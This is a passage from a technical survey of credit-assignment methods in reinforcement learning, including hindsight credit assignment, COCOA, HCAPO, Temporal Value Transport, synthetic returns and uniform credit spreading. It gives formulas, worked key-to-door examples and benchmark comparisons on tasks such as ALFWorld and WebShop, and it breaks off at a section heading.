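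Let $F_t$ be information from later in the episode, and let $V(s_t, F_t)$ be the expected return given both the state and that information. The update is

$$\Delta\theta = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,\big(G_t - V(s_t, F_t)\big).$$

Mesnard and colleagues proved that this update is unbiased if $F_t$ is independent of the action $a_t$, given the state. Megan's skill meets this condition because Alice's actions don't affect it. Mesnard and colleagues also proved that the average squared difference between the return and the new baseline is no larger than with an ordinary baseline.

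In the key example, the number of apples meets the condition. Suppose the agent finds six apples on average. The ordinary baseline at the start is then 8, so the episode with the key and three apples has an estimated advantage of 0, and the one with nine apples and no key has $+1$. If the baseline includes the number of apples $n$, it becomes $2 + n$, and the estimates change to $8 - 5 = +3$ with the key and $9 - 11 = -2$ without it.

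Whether the door opened does not meet the condition, because it depends on the key. A baseline that also included this fact would predict every return exactly, so all the advantages would be 0 and the agent would learn nothing. Mesnard and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness, since the agent attributes every outcome to chance.

In their method, one network learns to summarize the whole episode in a way that helps predict the return. A second network predicts the agent's action from the state and the summary. The first network is penalized whenever the summary makes this prediction better than the policy's own probabilities, which trains it to leave out information about the action.

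In a one-step task with a noisy reward, ordinary policy gradients got much worse as the noise increased, while the new method was mostly unaffected. Weakening the penalty badly reduced its performance. The method also did worse than usual when there was very little noise, because some information about the action remained in the summary and the method attributed part of the agent's success to luck.

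In the version of Key-to-Door with apples worth either 1 or 10 each, a standard actor-critic needed about 3 billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening the door. The new method solved the task quickly and consistently, and beat both versions of hindsight credit assignment. When every apple was worth 1, the actor-critic and the new method both solved the task, but the hindsight versions struggled even to collect the apples. Mesnard and colleagues suggest that the hindsight versions depend too heavily on their learned classifiers.

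### Why detailed states bring the noise back

Meulemans and colleagues identified a more basic fault in the state version, which remains even with a perfect classifier. An agent usually needs detailed states to act well, but those details can also reveal its earlier actions. If every sequence of actions leads to its own state, any later state reveals all the earlier actions. The hindsight probability is then 1 for each action the agent took and 0 for the others, regardless of whether they affected the reward. Meulemans and colleagues proved that, in this case, a slightly simplified form of the method is identical to REINFORCE.

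This happens in the key example if the state in the apple room shows whether the agent has the key. The ratio for taking the key is then 2 for the apples as well as the door. The episode with three apples pushes the policy by $0.25 \times 2 \times 8 = +4$ and the one with nine apples pushes it by $-0.25 \times 2 \times 9 = -4.5$, exactly as in REINFORCE. Hindsight credit assignment removes the noise from the apples only if the model assigns credit for them without information about the key.

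Their solution, Counterfactual Contribution Analysis (COCOA), conditions on a description $u$ of the rewarding outcome. It weights each later reward by a *contribution coefficient*:

$$w(s, a, u) = \frac{P(A_t = a \mid S_t = s,\, u \text{ occurs later})}{\pi(a \mid s)} - 1.$$

For the door, the coefficient is $+1$ for taking the key and $-1$ for leaving it. For an apple, both are 0.

The description can be the reward itself or learned features of the object that gave it. Meulemans and colleagues proved that the method is unbiased if the description contains everything needed to predict the reward. They also proved, for a simplified case with one decision and one final reward, that updates are less noisy when the description contains less information about past actions. In that case, using the reward alone gives the least noise and REINFORCE gives the most.

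The researchers tested COCOA on a one-dimensional Key-to-Door task with 100 steps between the key and the door. The task was simple enough to compute the coefficients exactly. With exact coefficients, COCOA's reward version solved the task almost immediately, as quickly as a method that knew the exact Q-values. The state and return versions of hindsight credit assignment barely improved on REINFORCE. COCOA also learned faster than every competitor when neural networks had to estimate the coefficients. Its performance stayed fairly stable as the researchers moved the door further away, while the other methods' performance fell.

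The reward alone can be too little information when different objects give the same reward. Suppose each apple in the small example is worth 5, like the door, and the agent finds six on average. It then receives 6.8 rewards of 5 on average with the key and 6.4 overall, so the coefficient for taking the key is $6.8/6.4 - 1 \approx 0.06$ for every apple and for the door. The estimated advantage is still $+2$ on average, but it again varies with how many apples the agent happens to find. In a similar test, the reward version of COCOA did noticeably worse, while the version with learned features still worked well because it could tell the objects apart.

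The opposite problem arises when rewards vary continuously. If every state has its own reward value, the reward carries as much information about past actions as the state does. Meulemans and colleagues suggest treating such rewards as noisy, so that the same reward could have come from several states.

### Noise in the immediate reward

COCOA reweights only later rewards. Like REINFORCE, it credits the current step's reward entirely to the action the agent just took. *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Ramesh, He and colleagues, 2026) showed that this can make learning very slow when immediate rewards are noisy, even with perfect hindsight probabilities.

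They used a version of the umbrella problem, in which the decision to take an umbrella in the morning matters only when it rains later. Each episode lasts 50 steps. The agent sees a forecast, and only its first action has any effect. Each step before the last gives a reward of $-0.08$ or $+0.12$ at random. The last reward is $+0.02$ if the first action matched the forecast and $-0.02$ if it didn't. The random rewards over an episode have a standard deviation of about 0.7, which is 35 times the size of the final reward. COCOA correctly gives the first action no credit for the later random rewards, but it still credits each later action with the random reward at its own step. This disturbs the policy network, which the agent uses at every step.

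Reward Hindsight Credit Assignment (R-HCA) fixes this by starting the sum at the current step:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k\, \frac{h_k(a \mid s, R_k)}{\pi(a \mid s)}\, R_k\right].$$

If a random reward gives no information about which action the agent took, every action has a ratio of 1 and the reward drops out of the update.

Ramesh and colleagues proved that R-HCA's updates are no noisier than COCOA's when the task is a single decision or when the only reward comes at the end. For a single decision, R-HCA replaces COCOA's update with its average over the actions that could have produced the observed reward. Averaging removes the randomness in which of those actions the agent took. In a two-action example with very noisy rewards, this reduced the variance of the update from 5.99 to 0.11. The guarantee doesn't extend to all tasks, because noise in COCOA's immediate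 term can cancel noise from later rewards.

With learned hindsight models, R-HCA was the fastest method on the umbrella task. COCOA came next, ahead of the actor-critic methods. The state version did no better than the actor-critics.

A second task, Planned Catch, shows when hindsight is worth using. A fruit falls for 39 steps, and the agent moves a paddle to catch it. The paddle freezes after the first $L$ steps, so a small $L$ means a long delay between the last useful action and the result. The agent receives a reward of 1 for catching the fruit or $-1$ for missing it, and a random reward of $+\kappa$ or $-\kappa$ at every earlier step.

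With strong noise ($\kappa = 1.5$) and only four useful steps, the actor-critic failed almost completely, while R-HCA learned well. When the agent could move the paddle until the end, the actor-critic became competitive despite the noise. With weaker noise ($\kappa = 0.5$), the actor-critic was the best method at nearly every delay. R-HCA performed about equally well whether the task was hard or easy.

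Standard methods also did better on two common benchmarks where useful feedback closely follows each action. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole, the actor-critic and both reward-based methods came close to the best possible score, and the actor-critic was slightly faster. In Lunar Lander, all the hindsight methods were far behind. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that this is because each reward combines speed, tilt and leg contact, so the action responsible is hard to identify with the hindsight model.

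Another practical difficulty is that the correct hindsight probabilities change with the policy, so the model usually has to train on recent episodes. To make this easier, COCOA and R-HCA both give the model the policy's current action probabilities. In R-HCA, the model learns a correction to these probabilities and can leave them unchanged when the future is uninformative.

### Language models that judge their own actions

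A language-model agent's context usually records its earlier actions, so conditioning on it would reveal what the agent did, as in the analysis by Meulemans and colleagues. An action can also be any piece of text, so training a classifier over all possible actions is impractical. Three methods published in 2026 avoid these problems by conditioning on how the episode ended. Two of them use the language model itself as the hindsight model.

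Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, call their method HCAPO. After an episode, they add the successful outcome to the prompt for each step and have the model compute the probability of the action it took. The score $p^H_t$ is the geometric mean of the action's token probabilities, so long actions don't score lower merely because of their length. The credit for step $t$ of an episode with final reward $R$ is

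$$Q^H_t = \rho_t\, \gamma^{T-t} R, \qquad \rho_t = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{p^H_t}{\text{average of } p^H \text{ over the episode}}\right),$$

where clipping keeps the ratio within fixed limits. They normalise this credit across a group of episodes and add it to the usual GRPO advantage. In successful episodes they discard any negative correction, so that a doubtful score can't count against an action that may have helped.

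The denominator in HCAPO's hindsight ratio is a weak point. In the original theory, it is the probability of the same action without knowledge of the outcome, but Tan and colleagues replace it with the average hindsight score of all the actions in the episode. Suppose an agent in an online shop chooses a product and then clicks "buy". The probability of choosing that product is 0.2 without knowledge of the outcome and 0.6 with it, while the probability of the click is 0.9 either way. The correct ratios are 3 for the product and 1 for the click. HCAPO divides both hindsight scores by their average, 0.75, and gets 0.8 and 1.2, so the routine click receives more credit than the choice of product.

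In *RELACE*, Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026) point out the missing denominator and restore it. They score each action with and without the outcome, divide the first score by the second, and then divide that ratio by its average over the episode. In the shop example, this gives 1.5 for the product and 0.5 for the click, which they clip to 1.2 and 0.8.

RELACE then compares the reweighted returns of actions taken from matching states in different episodes of the same task. An earlier method, GiGPO, makes the same comparison with ordinary returns. In WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must buy a product that fits a description, GiGPO succeeded in 73.8% of tasks. Weighting the returns by the hindsight score alone gave 75.8%, and the full method reached 79.4%. The full method's advantage over the score alone supports restoring the denominator. However, RELACE used a discount factor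 of 0.6 and the GiGPO baseline used 0.95, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of hindsight.

Even with the right denominator, the scores are not true hindsight probabilities. RELACE's prompt replaces the original task with an instruction to reach the final page or observation. The scores therefore measure how likely the model is to take each action when instructed to reach that result, which can differ from how likely it is to have taken the action given that the result occurred. A lucky mistake might have led to the right product, but a model instructed to reach that product would give the mistake a low probability. Chakrabarti and Indurthi say that their weights represent "retrospective relevance rather than causal contribution" and don't claim that the method is unbiased.

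Scoring took only about 8% of training time in both methods, because a model can score existing text much faster than it can write new text. Tan and colleagues found that agents trained with HCAPO finished WebShop tasks in about 5.8 steps on average, compared with 7.8 for GRPO. They also report a steady fall in redundant actions, but they define an action as redundant when its hindsight score is low, and training rewards high scores. The shorter episodes are therefore better evidence that the agents became more efficient.

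### A hindsight ratio without a hindsight model

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, avoid scoring actions altogether. Let $p(s)$ be the probability that the agent eventually succeeds from state $s$. If each action leads to one definite next state $s'$, and the chance of success depends only on the current state, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{h(a \mid s, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{success} \mid s)} = \frac{p(s')}{p(s)}.$$

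In the key example, if success means opening the door, the chance of success is 0.4 at the start and 0.8 once the agent has the key. The ratio is 2, the same as before.

GraphHCA uses the logarithm of this ratio as the credit for a step. It closely resembles RUDDER, which rewards the change in the probability of success, but it measures that change on a logarithmic scale. A step that raises the chance of success from 1% to 2% gets the same credit in GraphHCA as one that raises it from 40% to 80%, while RUDDER would give the second step 40 times as much credit as the first.

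Zhu and colleagues estimate the probabilities by combining eight episodes of the same task into a graph in which identical states share a node. Successful endings have a value of 1 and failures 0. Every other state gets the average value of the states that followed it, weighted by how often the agent moved to each and multiplied by 0.95 to favour short routes. A failed episode can therefore earn credit for reaching a state from which another episode succeeded.

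The method then compares the credits of actions taken from the same state. Since $p(s)$ is the same for all of them, the method in practice ranks actions by the estimated chance of success from the next state. The credit is derived from the hindsight formula, but the agent uses something very similar to an ordinary value estimate.

This takes 0.14 seconds per training iteration, or 0.06% of the total time. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks such as cooling a potato and putting it on the table, a 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded 95.7% of the time when Zhu and colleagues valued each state by the average of its continuations, and 90.1% when they used the best continuation instead.

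The main limitation is that different episodes have to pass through the same states. A state that occurs only once gives no step-level credit, and if no state recurs, the method reduces to GRPO. This requirement is reasonable for an online shop with a fixed set of pages, but two attempts at a written proof would rarely share more than their opening lines.

### Comparing the results

All three papers trained Qwen2.5 models on ALFWorld and WebShop and compared their method with GRPO. The table gives success rates in percent.

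| Method | Model size | ALFWorld, GRPO | ALFWorld, method | WebShop, GRPO | WebShop, method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | 1.5B | 72.8 | 87.0 | 56.8 | 68.5 |
| GraphHCA | 1.5B | 71.1 | 95.7 | 64.1 | 81.3 |
| RELACE | 1.5B | 77.9 | 96.4 | 71.4 | 79.4 |
| HCAPO | 7B | 77.6 | 91.4 | 66.1 | 73.8 |
| GraphHCA | 7B | 73.4 | 96.9 | 75.4 | 82.4 |
| RELACE | 7B | 83.3 | 97.7 | 75.0 | 82.3 |

Every method beats the GRPO result in its own paper, often by a wide margin. But the GRPO results differ between papers by up to 15 percentage points for the same model and benchmark, so the gains are not directly comparable. On WebShop, HCAPO's 73.8% with the larger model is below the GRPO results in both later papers.

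Hindsight methods improve less on methods that already compare actions from the same state than they do on GRPO. With the larger model, HCAPO beat GiGPO by 0.6 points on ALFWorld and 1 point on WebShop, both within the variation between runs. GraphHCA's strongest competitor was GraphGPO, which builds the same kind of graph but gives credit for getting closer to the goal by the shortest known path. With the smaller model, GraphHCA led GraphGPO by 4.7 points on ALFWorld and tied it on WebShop. Much of the improvement over GRPO therefore seems to come from comparing actions step by step, which requires no hindsight model.

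## The view that memory should carry value back to earlier steps

Hindsight methods train a model to work back from an outcome to the actions behind it. An agent with a memory may already have made that connection. If it reaches the door and recalls picking up the key, a learning algorithm can use that recall to send credit directly from the door to the pickup. Two DeepMind methods build on this idea, Temporal Value Transport (TVT) by Hung and colleagues and synthetic returns by Raposo and colleagues.

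### Temporal Value Transport

The agent in TVT writes a compressed record of every step into a memory. At each step it also reads from the memory by producing three search keys and, for each key, retrieving a weighted average of the records that match it best. The *read weight* $w_{t'}[t]$ is the share of a read at step $t'$ that comes from the record of step $t$. The agent also sets a *read strength*, which determines how sharply the read concentrates on the best matches. It learns to recall whatever helps it choose actions and predict value.

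TVT uses these reads to change the rewards of a finished episode:

1. It finds each period in which the read strength exceeds a threshold of 2, and takes the peak of that period as step $t'$.
2. It takes the agent's value estimate from the following step, $\hat V_{t'+1}$, which is the first to reflect what the agent recalled.
3. It adds a share of that value to the reward of each earlier step $t$, in proportion to the read weight:

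$$r_t \leftarrow r_t + \alpha\, w_{t'}[t]\, \hat V_{t'+1}, \qquad \alpha = 0.9.$$

4. It leaves out the last $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps before the recall, because ordinary learning can handle those. With the discount factor of 0.96 that Hung and colleagues used, this is 25 steps, or 1.67 seconds of play.

The agent then trains on the new rewards in the usual way. In the small Key-to-Door example, an agent at the door with the key expects a return of 4. If half of its read weight falls on the step where it took the key, that step earns an extra $0.9 \times 0.5 \times 4 = 1.8$. If it had not taken the key, the value at the door would be 0 and the recall would add no reward.

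The low discount factor is part of the method. In the full task, the apple phase lasts 450 steps, and discounting at 0.96 shrinks the reward behind the door to about a hundred-millionth of its value. The agent therefore learns about the key almost entirely through the transported value. The same discounting removes most of the noise from the apples. Hung and colleagues found that the returns TVT used in the key phase had nearly 100 times less variance than the undiscounted returns.

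### What TVT learned

Hung and colleagues first checked that the agent could remember. In Passive Visual Match, it sees a coloured square, collects apples for 30 seconds, and then picks the matching square from four. The right choice earns 10 and a wrong one earns 1, so guessing earns 3.25 on average. The memory agent solved this without TVT, and needed roughly the same number of episodes whether the delay was 0 or 60 seconds. An agent without the memory did little better than chance. The memory agent also did worse without the training objective that made each record detailed enough to reconstruct what it had seen.

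Active Visual Match adds a credit assignment problem, because the agent has to find the square in a two-room maze. With apples worth 5 points each, the memory agent without TVT reached a score of about 4.5, because it sometimes saw the square by accident. The agent with TVT learned to look for the square, and learned faster than the agent without TVT did when the apples were worth nothing. The agent with TVT also solved a version with a 60-second delay.

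Key-to-Door is a harder test for a method based on recall, since the best action at the door is the same whatever the agent remembers. TVT still worked, because the agent cannot predict the value of standing at the door without recalling whether it took the key. None of the comparison agents fetched the key reliably. Changing the key's colour from black to blue made no difference, so the recall did not depend on the key looking like the door.

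Three further tasks tested variations:

- In Two Negative Keys, the agent eventually loses 1 point with the red key, 10 with the blue key and 20 with neither. TVT learned to take the red key.
- In Key-to-Door-to-Match, the agent needs a key to reach a room that shows a coloured square, and must later pick the matching square. Two 15-second apple phases separate these events. TVT carried value from the final choice to the room, and from the room to the key. The other agents chose at chance level.
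- In Latent Information Acquisition, touching an object reveals whether it will later earn 20 points or lose 10. Agents without TVT collected every object in the last phase and averaged 15 points, half of what a perfect agent would average. TVT learned to test all three objects first and then to tell the good ones from the bad.

These results are strong for tasks built around a single delayed event, but TVT can hurt performance when a task doesn't need long-range credit. On three control tasks, it matched the same agent without TVT on one, finished modestly lower on another, and learned more slowly and scored lower on the third, where the agent must remember which direction goes with each picture. In the published version of the paper, Hung and colleagues acknowledge that transported value biases the objective in such tasks. TVT also can't strengthen a connection between two events until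 the agent has experienced both. They report that it was never triggered in Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent must stumble on a long sequence of actions before it sees any reward.

### Objections to transporting value

Arjona-Medina and colleagues correctly object that TVT does not guarantee that the optimal policies stay the same, and that it leaves expected future rewards well above zero. TVT adds value at the key without subtracting it at the door. In the example, the episode's total reward was originally 5. If the other half of the read weight also falls on old steps, the total rises to 8.6, and some of the extra 3.6 goes to steps that may have had nothing to do with the key.

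TVT also transports the whole value of the later state, including any part that the remembered event did not affect. If the agent strongly recalls an old moment while standing among apples, that moment receives credit for the apples. Hung and colleagues reduce this risk with a small penalty on strong reads, which discourages recall that doesn't help the agent.

Raposo and colleagues make the related criticism that TVT cannot divide a reward among several partial causes because it has no model of the reward. Suppose an agent catches 7 of 20 balls and receives 7 points at the end. If it recalls all 20 attempts equally, TVT credits each one with $0.9 \times 7/20 \approx 0.32$, whether it was a catch or a miss.

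Their second criticism is that TVT requires the remembered step and the recall to be in the same segment, while large-scale training usually cuts an episode into short segments. Hung and colleagues avoided this problem in their main experiments by training on whole episodes, which lasted several hundred steps, but that becomes difficult in a game with thousands of steps.

### Synthetic returns

Raposo and colleagues replace recall with a regression. Their method, *state-associative learning*, also keeps a record of every state in the episode, but it trains a network to predict each reward from the states that came before it:

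$$r_t \approx g(s_t) \sum_{k<t} c(s_k) + b(s_t).$$

Here $c(s_k)$ is the contribution of an earlier state, and $b(s_t)$ is the part of the reward that the current state predicts alone. The gate $g(s_t)$ lies between 0 and 1 and controls whether earlier states count toward this reward. For an apple, the gate can be 0 and $b$ can be 1. At the door, the gate can open so that the earlier states account for the reward.

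The contribution $c(s)$ is the *synthetic return*. It depends only on the state itself, so once the network has learned it, the agent can compute it on entering a state, long before the reward arrives. The agent then trains on

$$\tilde r_t = \alpha\, c(s_t) + \beta\, r_t,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fixed weights. Ordinary temporal-difference learning on this reward handles short delays, and the synthetic return handles long ones.

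When the only reward comes at the end, as in the catching example, this is very similar to fitting per-step rewards to episode totals. A contribution of 1 for a catch and 0 for a miss gives the right total of 7.

The regression doesn't determine the contributions uniquely. Setting $b$ to 10, a catch to $+0.5$ and a miss to $-0.5$ also gives 7, since $10 + 3.5 - 6.5 = 7$. This form is more useful because each contribution measures how much better or worse than usual the event was. In the key example, where the agent takes the key half the time, the corresponding contributions are $+2$ for taking the key and $-2$ for leaving it, which equal the true advantages.

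The gate adds another ambiguity. Halving $g$ and doubling every $c$ leaves the prediction unchanged but doubles the bonus. Raposo and colleagues acknowledge that the two functions are poorly constrained, and that when several earlier states predict the same reward, the regression does not determine which one gets the credit. As in RUDDER, the key can also get no credit, which happens here if $b$ predicts the reward from the state at the door and leaves nothing for $c$ to predict.

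Like TVT, the method can count a reward twice, once as a synthetic return and once through ordinary learning. Raposo and colleagues found no problem in practice, because discounting removes most of the second count when the delay is long. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 5 that arrives 60 steps later is worth less than 0.01 at the earlier step.

### Tests of synthetic returns

Raposo and colleagues added synthetic returns to IMPALA, a standard actor-critic agent that trains on data from many parallel copies, and compared the combination with IMPALA alone. They did not run TVT or RUDDER on the same tasks, so these experiments do not show which of the three methods is best.

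The Chain task isolates the mechanism. The agent moves left or right for 10 steps and then gets 1 point if it visited a particular state, seven steps to the right of the start. Raposo and colleagues set the discount factor to zero just before the reward, so ordinary learning could not pass value back to earlier steps and IMPALA alone was certain to fail. With synthetic returns, the agent solved the task, and the learned contribution was close to zero everywhere except for a peak at the important state.

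In a delayed version of Catch, the agent makes 20 attempts to catch a falling ball and learns its score only at the end. With synthetic returns, it reached a perfect score of 20 after 60 million steps. IMPALA alone averaged 13 after 200 million steps and did much worse as the number of attempts per episode grew. The synthetic return rose at each catch and dipped slightly at each miss.

In the grid version of Key-to-Door, the agent with synthetic returns learned to fetch the key consistently and still collected all the apples. The synthetic return rose sharply when the agent took the key and stayed almost flat afterwards. It rose in the same way in a variant where opening the door earned nothing but ended a penalty of 1 point per step. The agent also chose correctly between two keys that led to losses of 1 and 2 points, in a task where an agent that failed to open the door lost 5 points.

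In the Atari game Pong, where rewards closely follow the actions that earn them, the agent learned equally fast with and without synthetic returns. This is some evidence that the extra signal is harmless when the agent doesn't need it, but the result comes from one game and four seeds.

### Atari Skiing

Skiing was one of the last Atari games that reinforcement learning agents mastered. The player steers downhill through a series of gates, and the game penalizes missed gates only at the end. Agent57, the first agent to reach human performance, needed 43.5 billion steps in its best run. With synthetic returns, IMPALA reached that level in under 1.5 billion steps, while IMPALA alone failed to learn. Raposo and colleagues report a 25-fold improvement.

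The Skiing agent used $\beta = 0$, so its policy never trained on the game's own reward. That reward only trained the regression, whose output the agent then maximised. The Skiing result shows that a learned signal can replace the environment's reward entirely. Setting $\beta = 0$ also removes a safeguard, because nothing in the policy's objective offsets an error in $c$, such as a contribution that the agent can collect repeatedly. Raposo and colleagues fitted $b$ first and used the earlier states to explain only what remained, which worked better than fitting everything at once.

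The result is also less reliable than the headline figure suggests. Raposo and colleagues ran 40 seeds with randomly chosen settings and reported the best four. Performance varied widely, even among seeds with similar settings. Forty full runs of 1.5 billion steps each would take 60 billion steps, more than Agent57's best run, although the team stopped the less promising runs early. The Agent57 figure is also from only its best seed. The comparison therefore shows how fast each agent can learn when training goes well, but little about how much total training is needed to get a good run.

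### Attention as a record of what mattered

An agent built on a language model processes its history through attention, which leaves a record of the earlier steps it drew on. *AttnSR* (2026) uses this record to reward earlier steps, much as TVT uses recall.

AttnSR starts at the final step and follows the model's attention backwards, multiplying by 0.85 for each link. Suppose the final step gives 20% of its attention to opening a fridge, and that step gave 30% of its attention to reading a note. The fridge then gets a relevance of $0.85 \times 0.2 = 0.17$, and the note gets $0.85 \times 0.3 \times 0.17 \approx 0.04$ through the fridge, even if the final step ignored it. AttnSR combines the results from six layers, reduces the share of recent steps, and converts the relevances into shares $p_k$ that add up to 1. The extra reward for step $k$ is

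$$s_k = 0.25\, C\, (R - \bar R)\, p_k,$$

where $R$ is the outcome, $\bar R$ a running average of outcomes, and $C$ a confidence between 0 and 1. The confidence is low when the attention is diffuse or the layers disagree, so it plays a similar role to TVT's threshold. Attention indicates only that a step was relevant, so the outcome decides whether the extra reward is positive or negative.

The experiments added AttnSR to PPO training of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. ScienceWorld is a set of simulated school science experiments.

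| Benchmark | Success, PPO | Success, with AttnSR | Average steps, PPO | Average steps, with AttnSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 91.2% | 97.1% | 19.3 | 15.5 |
| ScienceWorld | 28.6% | 30.9% | 30.7 | 21.5 |
| WebShop | 40.2% | 41.0% | 5.9 | 8.0 |

Only the ALFWorld gain is statistically significant after correction for testing three benchmarks. On WebShop, the average score, which gives credit for partly correct purchases, fell from 70.7 to 69.7. A control that simply gave later steps larger shares reached 92.3% on ALFWorld, so the choice of steps seems to matter. But the control also dropped the confidence term, and each method was trained only once.

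*AttnSR* states that the method may change which policy is best, since the extra rewards alter the total. The change is limited for pass-or-fail tasks, where a success always totals between 1 and 1.25 and a failure between $-0.25$ and 0. No failure can therefore outscore a success, although the agent can gain a little by concentrating its attention more.

### Citations and retrieval

An agent can also name the steps that mattered. In *Self-Credit*, Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026) train search agents that, when their context fills up, write a summary and cite the earlier turns that supplied the important evidence. In successful episodes, training gives the cited turns a larger advantage than the others.

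An agent rewarded for its own citations could cite everything, so Yin and colleagues compare citations across several attempts at the same question. A cited search gets the most credit if at least two successful attempts and no failed ones cite a similar search. If a failed attempt cites it too, it gets no extra credit. A search cited at least twice, and only by failed attempts, gets a stronger penalty. This comparison requires different attempts to contain matching actions, which is reasonable for searches because two queries can count as the same if they return mostly the same documents.

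On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of questions that take many searches to answer, the method beat the strongest competing training method by 8.5 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter one. The test set has 83 questions, so the larger gain amounts to about seven questions. The method also led by 4.9 points on GAIA and 4.7 on xBench-DeepSearch, two web-research benchmarks.

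Selvakumar uses similarity in place of attention or citations. In AppWorld, where an agent completes tasks by operating simulated apps, the method marks every turn that changes something in an app. It then gives more weight in the update to the marked turns whose output is most similar to the final output, measured by shared words. Success at the end of training was 45.8%, compared with 35.4% for the same training with equal weights. Each method was run once, and with 48 rollouts logged per step, those rates correspond to 22 and 17 successes. Selvakumar therefore presents the result as a demonstration, not a confirmed effect.

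### Credit for the memory itself

In other recent work, the agent must learn to manage its memory. *MemQ* (2026) keeps the language model fixed and learns which memories are worth retrieving. When the agent uses some memories in a task and stores a new one, MemQ records the old ones as its parents. If the new memory later proves useful, its parents and their parents get a share of the credit that shrinks with each generation.

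*Hindsight Memory-PRM* (2026) tests whether a memory was needed. The agent answers a question using its memories, then the method deletes one and has the agent answer again. If a correct answer becomes wrong, the step that wrote the deleted memory receives credit. This is stronger evidence than retrieval or attention, because an agent can look up a memory without needing it. The test can still miss useful memories, since deleting one of two copies of a fact would leave the answer unchanged.

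In *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity*, Strauss, Sotirakis and colleagues (2026) propose crediting an observation with its *value of information*, the amount by which knowing it improves the agent's later decisions. They prove that this gives a lower bound on the optimal value of the action that obtained the observation, but they have not yet tested the learning algorithm.

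In Active Visual Match, knowing the colour raises the expected reward from 3.25 to 10, so seeing the square would receive 6.75 in credit. TVT would transport a share of the full 10, including the part the agent could have got by guessing. In Key-to-Door, remembering the key does not change what the agent should do at the door, so the memory has no value of information. The credit for picking up the key would have to come from another method.

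## The view that spreading credit evenly is enough

Every method so far estimates which steps mattered. The simplest alternative gives all steps in an episode the same credit and relies on averaging across episodes to distinguish useful steps from the rest. Useful steps appear more often in high-return episodes, so their average credit is higher. This requires no learned model of credit, and in some experiments it has outperformed more selective methods.

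### Guidance rewards

*Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing* (Gangwani, Zhou and Peng, 2020) gives each state-action pair a *guidance reward*, the average return of the past episodes that contain it. In the small Key-to-Door example, episodes in which the agent takes the key return $4 + m$ on average and the others return $m$. The two guidance rewards therefore differ by 4, which is the true difference in Q-values, even though one can't tell from any single episode which of its steps mattered.

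They derive the rule by smoothing the usual objective. Instead of scoring a new episode by its own return, they score it by the returns of past episodes that share a step with it. Let $\beta$ be the policy that collected the past episodes, and let $p_\beta(\tau; s,a)$ be the distribution of its episodes that contain action $a$ in state $s$. For a new episode $\hat\tau$, pick step $t$ with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$, then pick a past episode that contains the same state and action. The expected score is

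$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\tau \sim \pi}\Big[(1-\gamma)\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r_g(\hat s_t, \hat a_t)\Big], \qquad r_g(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\beta(\tau;\, s,a)}[R(\tau)],$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the return. Apart from the constant $1-\gamma$, this is the ordinary reinforcement learning objective with $r_g$ as the reward, so any standard algorithm can optimise it.

In practice, Gangwani and colleagues rescale the returns to lie between 0 and 1 and update the averages as the agent collects new episodes. For large tasks, they label each stored step with the return of its episode and rely on the value network for the averaging, because it gives similar steps similar values.

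On MuJoCo locomotion tasks where the agent saw only the total reward at the end, agents trained with guidance rewards learned faster than the same algorithm without them on every task. They also learned faster than a Transformer trained to predict returns on the tasks with results for both. With TD3, a standard actor-critic algorithm, guidance rewards raised the final score from 235 to 2,981 in Hopper and from $-123$ to 6,844 in HalfCheetah. In a task where a robot arm inserts a peg into a hole, the score was 160 with guidance rewards and 104 without, while random actions scored 90. Randomized return decomposition, a later method from Ren and colleagues, beat uniform redistribution on most of the tasks they tested.

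Guidance rewards can also favour the wrong plan. In the earlier choice between a sure 0.8 on the left and either 1 or 0 on the right, guidance rewards from random past episodes equal the Q-values, so they favour going left, by 1.6 to 1.5. An agent that keeps exploring can recover, because it will learn to take the 1 whenever it goes right. Once the episodes that go right return more than 0.6 on average, the guidance rewards favour going right. An agent that stops going right before then will keep the worse plan. Gangwani and colleagues acknowledge the risk of such "deceptive" rewards, although they didn't see it in their experiments.

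### The same credit in different places

The most direct test of even spreading comes from *Coverage, Not Targeting* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, September 2026). It used the retail tasks of $\tau^2$-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer by calling tools, and a program checks the final state of the shop's database.

For each random seed, they collected one batch of episodes from the Qwen3-14B model and trained several copies of the model on that same batch, with a single policy update each. Three copies used the same advantage, computed from how much of the database the agent had got right, and differed only in how they assigned it:

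- Even spreading gave the full advantage to every turn, as GRPO normally does.
- Progress-turn credit divided the advantage among the turns that improved the database, in proportion to the improvement.
- Random placement moved those same shares to randomly chosen turns.

Random placement is the important control because it concentrates the credit as much as the progress-turn scheme does but removes the information about where progress happened. If that information is valuable, random placement should do worse.

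| Training | Score on held-out tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 0.522 |
| Pass-or-fail reward, spread evenly | 0.484 |
| Graded reward, spread evenly | 0.563 |
| Graded reward, progress turns | 0.510 |
| Graded reward, random turns (four seeds) | 0.513 |

The score is the average share of the required database changes that the agent made correctly. Spreading credit evenly scored higher than progress-turn credit on all five seeds. It also had a higher success rate by the benchmark's own measure, at 40.3% versus 34.0%.

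Random placement scored 0.014 higher than progress-turn credit on the four seeds they share, with a 95% confidence interval from $-0.07$ to $+0.10$. The data show no benefit from choosing the right turns, but they can't rule out a benefit of 0.07, which would be larger than the gap between progress-turn credit and even spreading.

The table also shows that a better final score can matter as much as where the credit goes. The model did worse after training with pass-or-fail rewards than with no training, while a three-level reward reached 0.560. When every attempt in a group fails, pass-or-fail rewards give no signal.

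### Why concentrated credit did worse

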